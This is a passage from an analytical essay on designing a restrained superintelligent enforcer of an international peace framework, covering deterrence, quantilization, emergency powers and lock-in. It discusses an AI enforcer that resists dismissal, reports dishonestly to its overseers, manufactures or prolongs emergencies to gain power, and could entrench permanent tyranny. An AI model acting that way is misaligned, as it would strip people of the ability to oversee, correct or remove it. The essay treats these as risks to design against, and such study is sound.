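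States would probably find it easier to accept an unpunished offender than an unprotected victim. If soldiers cross a border and leave the next day, both governments can accept the enforcer's decision not to penalize anyone. If the soldiers stay, doing nothing gives one side the other's land. The parties could therefore agree that the enforcer may waive penalties but must always restore the border. They could also accept an enforcer that chooses its response at random, if every possible response gave the victim an agreed minimum of protection. Random choice would protect all the parties by making the enforcer less likely to exploit a gap in the mandate.

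It also helps to agree on exceptions before anyone knows who will benefit. That works for lost patrols, which could come from any country, but not for Taiwan, where everyone knows which side gains from inaction. Leaving arrests there to the enforcer's discretion would only postpone the dispute until the first arrest. The parties would do better to negotiate an explicit compromise, as the night-watchman essay suggests, even though its wording would also be imperfect.

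### Where the comparison breaks down

Much of the moderation in human institutions comes from practical limits rather than design. Police officers get tired, budgets run out, and nobody can watch every road. Hartzog and colleagues note that automation can reduce the cost of each act of enforcement to almost nothing. A police force told to stop a campaign to retire the enforcer might visit a few of its organizers, but an AI enforcer could monitor them all on the same afternoon. Such a system would leave a breach unanswered only by deliberate choice, and that choice would need a justification that an overworked police force doesn't have to give.

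Human officials also share much of their common sense with the people they police. *The letter versus the spirit of the law* discusses theories that ordinary people judge guilt by shared social norms as well as by the written law. An officer who has driven down the same hill knows why a car might briefly go too fast. An AI enforcer might know this too but give it no weight, like the robot with the vase.

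Having a single enforcer handle every case also changes the pattern of mistakes. If 1,000 officials handle one case each, and each has an independent 1% chance of misreading clause A, about ten will get it wrong, and their colleagues can notice. If a single enforcer handles all 1,000 cases and has a 1% chance of misreading the clause, the expected number of mistakes is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that it makes none and a 1% chance that it gets every case wrong.

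Finally, governments can replace officials. Rost explains that legislatures can hand power to central banks and regulators because legislatures can monitor these bodies, judge their performance and take the power back. A superhuman enforcer would understand the signatories far better than they understood it, and clause B would give it a reason to resist dismissal. Rost also finds that safeguards that normally work separately begin to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the system. Published priorities, appeals and proportionality review would all have this problem if the signatories couldn't tell whether the enforcer reported its actions honestly.

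## What does a restrained enforcer lose when it must defend the framework?

An enforcer of world peace would face some opponents who wanted to defeat it altogether, whereas most people who break a speed limit aren't trying to abolish the traffic police. The limits on how hard the enforcer could act wouldn't bind those opponents.

### Opponents who search without limits

Suppose one attack plan in 100,000 would get past the enforcer's defences. A government that drafts ten plans will almost certainly not find one that works, while a government whose AI system drafts a million can expect to find about ten. The same reasoning applies to gaps in the mandate, so limiting the enforcer's search makes it less likely to find those gaps, but also less likely to find the gaps in its defences before an opponent does.

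Game theorists have studied contests between players with unequal computing power. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) reviews earlier work on the Prisoner's Dilemma and on Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In both games, a dominant strategy exists against an opponent limited to polynomial-time computation, the usual standard for what remains practical as a problem grows. However, certain learning rules protect the weaker player by limiting its opponent's gain to what the opponent could have got by committing to a strategy in advance, and finding the best way to exploit some other learners is computationally intractable.

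Random choice also helps. A player who tosses a fair coin in Matching Pennies wins half the time on average, however much computing power the opponent has. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) similarly shows that an agent whose adversary can penalize its actions protects itself by spreading its choices over many of them. According to *When to use quantilization*, an adversary can defeat any strategy that puts much more weight on one action by placing all the loss there. A quantilizer's unpredictability therefore gives it a defensive advantage over a maximizer, but it also means the quantilizer sometimes selects a weak response. In the earlier example of troops massing on a border, a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 would send only sanctions and monitors 40% of the time.

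### Acts just below the limit

Opponents can exploit each kind of limit. If the enforcer must keep at least a 95% chance of a year without a large-scale attack, it has no reason to respond to a 4% risk. An aggressor could prepare openly until the enforcer's estimate approached 5%, then hide the rest of its preparations. A stricter standard would leave less room for this, but it would also bring back the pressure to maximize, as seen in the yearly figures.

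Opponents could also exploit the capped version of clause A, which gives the enforcer no reason to prevent a second attack in the same year. An aggressor could make the smallest attack that meets the definition in January and launch the real invasion in February.

If the enforcer's budget is five rounds of measures a year, opponents can use it up with five false crises and then attack. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a related problem, in which an inspector has a fixed number of visits and the inspected party can count them. That party may cheat repeatedly, for example by diverting a little nuclear material at a time until it has enough for a bomb. If the inspector can commit to a suitable random strategy, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. This is encouraging because signatories who could verify the enforcer's decision rule would have good reason to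 believe its commitments. But the result also implies that the enforcer should avoid using its last inspection, or at least hide how many it has left.

Opponents can also divide a large breach into small ones. Thomas Schelling, in a passage quoted by Good Authority's *Salami tactics in the East China Sea*, describes a child told not to go in the water who sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and is soon swimming almost out of sight. Maass, in *Salami Tactics* (2021), studies the international version, in which a state repeatedly carries out faits accomplis, limited changes made without its rival's consent that the rival must then accept or reverse. Maass cites research by Dan Altman, who found that since the First World War states have made about nine territorial gains through faits accomplis for every one made through coercive threats. Colas (2022), in *Defining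 and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, observes that American deterrence nevertheless often concentrates on invasions. Clause A also covers only large-scale attacks.

In Maass's model, the defender gives way when

r > v × (i + x)

Here r is the cost of retaliating, v is the chance that retaliation reverses the change, i is the influence lost, and x is the further loss the defender expects if it gives way. Suppose retaliation costs 10 and has a 50% chance of working. If the change costs the defender 6 and it fears losing another 4 later, retaliating saves only 5 on average, so the defender gives way. If it fears losing another 20, retaliating saves 13 on average and is worth the cost. An aggressor therefore wants each step to look like its final one. It can claim limited aims, or say that a patrol strayed by mistake or that private citizens acted on their own. *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas* (Troitskiy,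 2026) gives Russia's sabotage of undersea cables in the Baltic as an example of an attack that stays below the threshold of war and can be plausibly denied.

An enforcer able to destroy weapons without hurting anyone would have a very low r, so it would rarely find retaliation too harmful. But its own limits would still make it let small breaches pass. If it ignored any seizure of less than 1% of a state's remaining territory, an aggressor could take half the country in about seventy steps. Adding up every change made without the affected state's consent since a fixed date would be a good way to prevent this, but the drafters would have to write another clause to require it.

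Opponents who know the restrictions on an enforcer's methods know which responses to expect. An enforcer that may act only on weapons near borders can't stop a large state from taking over its neighbour by rigging an election. If a quantilizer's base distribution contains no effective response to some kind of attack, an opponent drafting a million plans would look for that kind. Keeping the restrictions secret would make this harder, but then the signatories couldn't check them.

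### How likely must failure be?

The enforcer doesn't have to be able to stop every attack if it can make attacking a bad bet. Suppose an aggressor gains G from a successful attack and loses L from a failed one, and the enforcer stops the attack with probability p. The attack isn't worth attempting if the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

p × L ≥ (1 − p) × G

which rearranges to

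p ≥ G / (G + L)

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) applies the same comparison to an individual who weighs a criminal profit against a fine. A 10% chance of being stopped is enough to deter someone who stands to gain 10 or lose 90, but the enforcer needs a 90% chance if the gain is 90 and the loss is 10.

Many ordinary threats resemble the 10% case. A prosperous state that covets a border province would gain some land but could lose its army, its trade and perhaps its government. A company considering an illegal training run might gain a few months' lead but lose its whole business. A restrained enforcer can handle threats like these. When troops mass on a border in the earlier example, the quantilizer sends peacekeepers or disables the weapons about 60% of the time. If either response would stop the attack, that is six times the required 10%.

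The 90% case is different. A government about to fall has little left to lose and may hope that a victory will save it. A group building its own superintelligence may expect to control the future if it succeeds. A 60% chance of failure wouldn't deter either of them.

The enforcer could try to deter attempts against the framework by punishing failed ones more severely. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, explain an argument by the economist Gary Becker. If a government raises a fine and lowers the chance of detection in proportion, the expected fine stays the same and the government saves money on policing. For an enforcer, that would mean severe penalties and light surveillance, which sounds attractive in a framework meant to intrude as little as possible.

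This works less well when the inspector also makes choices. Spengler, a researcher at the University of York, reports George Tsebelis's objection that Becker's result holds only if the chance of detection does not depend on what inspectors and potential violators do. Inspectors may relax if they think a harsh penalty has solved the problem, and potential violators can anticipate that.

Severe penalties also remove the reason to stop at a minor breach. If kidnapping and murder carry the same sentence, a kidnapper faces no extra punishment for killing the victim. Likewise, a government that would lose its army for crossing a border by one kilometre faces no extra penalty for sending the army to the capital. Polinsky and Shavell call the solution marginal deterrence, which usually means that penalties rise with the harm done. They acknowledge that this may leave the penalties for lesser breaches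 too low to deter them. If a small seizure of land is worth 1 and the penalty for failure is 0.1, the enforcer would need about a 91% chance of stopping the seizure to deter it.

Mistakes weaken deterrence too. Suppose the enforcer wrongly penalizes peaceful states with probability e. Staying peaceful then has an expected loss of e × L, and the condition becomes

p ≥ (G + e × L) / (G + L)

Some restraint makes deterrence stronger, because an enforcer that acts on weak suspicion gives governments less reason to behave well. If a government gains 10 by getting away with a violation and loses 90 when punished, a 10% chance of punishment is enough to deter it. If it also faces a 20% chance of being punished when it complies, the chance of punishment for a violation must rise to 28%.

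Whether the enforcer stops an attack or punishes it afterwards also matters. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, offenders keep their gain even if they are caught, so deterrence requires p × L to be at least G. With a gain of 90 and a loss of 10, even certain punishment wouldn't deter the attack. Maass reaches a similar conclusion from history. Russia's prime minister estimated that Western sanctions after the seizure of Crimea had cost Russia more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, but Russia kept Crimea. Instead of relying on threats to retaliate later, Maass recommends denying quick victories in advance, for example by fortifying key points and stationing forces that can improve local defences. This approach suits a restrained enforcer because signatories can inspect and approve fortifications in peacetime.

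### Threats that deterrence does not reach

Deterrence depends on an opponent who has something to lose and weighs it against the chance of failure. A terrorist who expects to die while releasing a virus may have almost nothing to lose, so the chance of failure needed to deter them approaches 100%. Deterrence can't prevent a laboratory accident, because nobody decides to attack. It also depends on the chance of failure the opponent perceives, so a government that wrongly believes it has found a way past the enforcer may attack anyway.

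Another problem is that an attacker who loses little by failing can keep trying. Suppose the enforcer stops 90% of cyberattacks and can't identify who launched them. An attacker who makes twenty independent attempts has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. A hostile AI system that can keep copies of itself might lose almost nothing when an attempt fails.

Against such threats, the enforcer has to take away the opponent's ability to do harm, which Polinsky and Shavell call incapacitation. They point out that its economic logic might justify imprisoning people who have committed no crime, simply because they are dangerous. For an enforcer, the same reasoning could justify closing every biology laboratory, or absorbing a small state that might one day be attacked. Unlike deterrence, incapacitation has no natural point at which the enforcer has done enough, so restraint is most needed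 here, even though this is also where it most weakens the enforcer's defense of the framework.

An enforcer that has to consult a panel before acting may also respond too late, even if its response is correct. *Timely inspection and deterrence* considers agreements with a "critical time", the longest that inspectors can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to achieve its purpose. That could be a few days for an engineered virus and a few minutes for a cyberattack.

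### How much restraint can a lead pay for?

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* expects peacekeeping to be fairly easy because the enforcer would be by far the most capable AI system and would make sure it stayed that way. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a more detailed case for the power of such a lead in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They conclude that nobody, except perhaps an alien civilization, could overthrow an institution that had uncontested military and economic dominance, a supply of AI agents that reliably shared its goals, and a drive to keep its power. They argue that this is feasible but don't claim that anyone is likely to build such an institution.

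A restrained enforcer can make up for less effort if its plans are better on average. Suppose the enforcer and an opponent both draft plans whose quality is normally distributed with the same spread, and both can recognize their best plan. If the opponent drafts a million plans and the enforcer drafts fewer, the enforcer's average plan must be better for its best plan to match the opponent's.

| Plans the enforcer drafts | Advantage its average plan needs, in standard deviations |
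|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 |

With only ten drafts, the enforcer's average plan would have to be better than about 99.95% of the opponent's plans. A person might have that much of an advantage over a small child, and the night-watchman proposal seems to assume that the enforcer has a similar advantage over everyone else.

Current leads are much smaller. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly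 closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart on a different measure.

These figures suggest that a national lead today could offset only a little restraint. If its limits set an enforcer back by the equivalent of six months' progress, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month, and a four-month lead would become a two-month deficit. However, none of the figures measures the ability to win a war, and nobody knows how to convert months of progress into standard deviations of plan quality.

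An enforcer built jointly by the United States and China could be considerably more restrained than one built by either alone and still defend the framework, because its competitors would be further behind. This assumes that neither country kept stronger systems for itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

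Even a long lead shrinks if the enforcer does not improve. The draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and leave those below 10²² unmonitored. But as algorithms and data improve, the same amount of computing produces a more capable model. The enforcer would stay ahead only if it improved too, or if the signatories kept lowering the thresholds or restricted research itself.

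*AGI and Lock-in* considers a dominant institution that relies on less than maximally effective AI, perhaps because that AI's goals are more stable. Better AI elsewhere would then threaten the institution, which might have to watch people closely enough to keep technology from advancing past the level of its own AI. A restrained enforcer could easily be in that position. The less forcefully it pursued peace, the more it might have to interfere with laboratories to keep its lead, unless that lead came from something other than effort.

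Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are mainly uncertain about cybersecurity. A world that depends on one powerful institution might be vulnerable to hacks that wouldn't cause worldwide problems if power were more widely spread. A large general lead over its opponents would do little to protect the enforcer if they could switch it off through a single flaw.

### Matching strength to the quality of the text

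The trade-off between gaps and threats can be put into a toy model. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has measured any of its quantities:

loss = a × s² + b / s

Here s is how hard the enforcer pursues its mandate, a is the danger from gaps in the text, and b is the threat from opponents. Pursuing the mandate harder makes the gaps more dangerous but reduces the harm opponents can do. The loss is smallest when s³ = b/(2a), where its rate of change, 2as − b/s², is zero.

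| Danger of gaps (a) | Threat (b) | Best strength (s) | Loss at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1/8 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 12 |

Cutting the danger of gaps to an eighth doubles the best strength and halves the loss. Better drafting and testing therefore make the enforcer safer at a given strength and also allow a stronger defence. An eightfold increase in the threat justifies the same doubling of strength, but the loss rises to 12 because the text hasn't improved. An enforcer that tries harder because its enemies force it to is therefore much worse off than one that does so because a good text makes it safe.

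Overconfidence about the text adds more loss than excessive caution about it. Suppose a is 1 and b is 2, but the signatories overestimate the text and choose a strength of 2. The loss is then 5 instead of 3. If a is really 1/8, b is still 2, and they cautiously choose a strength of 1, the loss is about 2.1 instead of 1.5. Underestimating the threat also increases the loss. If a is 1 and b is 16, a strength of 1 gives a loss of 17 instead of 12. A general preference for caution therefore doesn't determine the right strength, because in this model caution about the text is a reason for less strength and caution about opponents is a reason for more.

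The model leaves out a lot. Real gaps may cause no harm until the enforcer reaches a certain strength, then cause a sudden disaster. Opponents would also adapt to whatever strength the signatories chose, and no finite number represents permanent tyranny very well.

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, an online post on AI alignment, proposes a similar kind of restraint. The agent would know how reliable its stated goal is and limit its optimization accordingly, for example by using a quantilizer whose setting depends on a bound on the goal's error. A commenter on the post replied that people will always be tempted to allow a little more optimization, since each increase does little harm until they discover that they have gone too far. Opponents would make this temptation much stronger, because every new threat would give people a respectable reason to allow more.

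The danger of gaps also varies between tasks. People can say almost exactly what they want from a missile interceptor, which must stop the missile without letting the debris hurt anyone, but they can't be that precise about keeping peace between two governments. The enforcer could therefore search very hard for ways to intercept missiles while limiting how hard it pursues diplomatic goals. This seems more promising than using one level of effort for everything, as long as the interceptor can't affect politics and the meaning of "missile" doesn't expand to include a crowd of marchers.

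### Mild in routine, strong in emergencies

The enforcer's strength could also vary over time, so that it drafts ten plans a day in peacetime and a million during an invasion. Governments do something similar when they declare a state of emergency, and their hardest question is who may declare one.

The enforcer is a poor choice to decide what counts as an emergency. If its score depends on preventing attacks, emergency powers nearly always help, so it has a reason to interpret events as emergencies. It might even let a small crisis grow until it qualified. Having the major powers vote instead would avoid this, but one of them may be the aggressor, and the attack may succeed before they meet.

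*A night-watchman ASI* suggests having one system decide what to do, another verify that the action is within the enforcer's limits, and a third carry it out. It also considers an American and a Chinese enforcer that oversee each other. The drafters could adapt either arrangement so that no system could give itself emergency powers by declaring an emergency.

Requiring two systems to agree would also reduce false alarms. Suppose a real emergency occurs on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, and a single alarm detects 99% of emergencies but goes off on 1% of ordinary days. It would produce three or four false alarms a year, and only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. If two independent alarms had to agree, about half of the declared emergencies would be real, and they would still catch 98% of real ones. But two systems trained on similar data might well make the same mistakes.

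False alarms matter because a single day at full strength can undo years of restraint. Suppose the planner that exploits a gap in one draft out of 100,000 makes one decision a day. With ten drafts per decision, it has about a 4% chance of finding an exploiting plan in a year. If an alarm raises that to a million drafts, it is almost certain to find one on the first day.

Letting the enforcer use stronger measures in an emergency would be safer than letting it search without limit for a response. The signatories could have it prepare responses in peacetime, such as ways of disabling tanks and missiles, for people to review. In an emergency, the enforcer could use those responses without waiting for a vote, but it would still need approval for anything new. This would work against fast, familiar attacks, but less well against an opponent who had searched for an attack that nobody had prepared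 for.

Opponents could also provoke alarms on purpose. A large state might fake an incursion by its small neighbour to get the enforcer to disable the neighbour's defences. Another might trigger emergencies repeatedly until governments lost patience and abolished the emergency powers. Limiting the enforcer to reversible measures, such as jamming weapons instead of destroying them, would make both tactics less rewarding.

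The Roman Republic offers some guidance on ending an emergency. A consul could name a dictator, usually someone other than himself, to deal with a crisis. The term was normally limited to six months. This arrangement worked for centuries, but Sulla and Julius Caesar later held the office without the usual time limit because each had an army that nobody in Rome could resist.

Germany's Weimar constitution gave its president broad emergency powers under Article 48. Parliament could demand that he revoke a measure, but he could dissolve parliament. In February 1933, after a fire at the parliament building, President Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties, and it stayed in force until the Nazi regime collapsed in 1945. A framework must therefore not give its enforcer any emergency power over the people who can end the emergency.

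An expiry date does little if renewal is too easy. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept renewing the one declared over Iran in 1979. South Africa's stricter constitution limits an emergency declaration to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and any extension after the first needs the votes of 60% of the Assembly's members. A framework could also require a larger majority for later extensions, though it would have to exclude the states involved in the dispute from voting.

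Even a well-designed emergency would have effects that outlast it. The enforcer would still have the plans it had found, along with any networks it had built and officials it had won over. Returning it to ten drafts a day would do little if it could choose from the million it had drafted during the war. The signatories would have to delete those plans, or restore a copy of the system from before the emergency, and then check what it had changed in the world.

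### Is a strong enforcer the greater danger?

Some critics would reject the whole exercise because any system strong enough to hold every state to a framework is also strong enough to rule them, and a permanent global tyranny might be worse than the wars the enforcer was meant to prevent. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that past regimes have ended because their leaders died, foreign armies invaded or their own soldiers rebelled. A dominant institution run by loyal AI systems could remove all of these causes, so a mistake in its mandate might last for millions of years. The essay adds that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change it by voting. That safeguard works only if the institution continues to respect the vote.

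In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue more broadly against radical new institutions. They say that markets and democracy have steered societies through industrialization, electrification and the atomic age, and that people should adapt these institutions to the far future instead of replacing them. They compare today's predictions of permanent catastrophe to Marx's prediction that capitalism would end in crisis, which they think overlooked how societies would respond. They also think the "long reflection", a proposed period of deliberation before humanity makes irreversible choices, could become illiberal in practice. The night-watchman enforcer is meant to create the conditions for something like it.

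Goldstein and Salib's historical argument has a weakness here. Liberal societies had time to correct their mistakes because no company or government could destroy everyone else in the meantime. If a small group could release an engineered virus that killed most people, there might be no later election to correct the mistake. They also imagine a future in which distant settlements agree on basic ground rules for peaceful relations. Someone would have to uphold those rules too, so the disagreement is partly about who should do it.

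Restraint makes the enforcer less likely to turn a gap in its mandate into a tyranny, but it doesn't reduce the power available to anyone who captures the system or removes the limit. Reducing that power means building a weaker enforcer, and an enforcer too weak to threaten a great power probably couldn't stop it from invading its neighbour. Several enforcers with separate territories would spread the danger, but they might also fight each other or leave a gap between their territories that an aggressor could use.

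The objection is most convincing for threats that states can already handle. A modest chance of failure can deter a government that would lose far more from a failed invasion than it could gain from a successful one, and alliances and fortifications may provide that chance without a global enforcer. The objection is less convincing for engineered viruses and rival superintelligences, where the chance of stopping an attack may need to be close to 100% and a single failure to stop one could be final. These threats make the strongest case for having an enforcer, but they also call for the most surveillance and the hardest pursuit, so a restrained enforcer would be least adequate against them.
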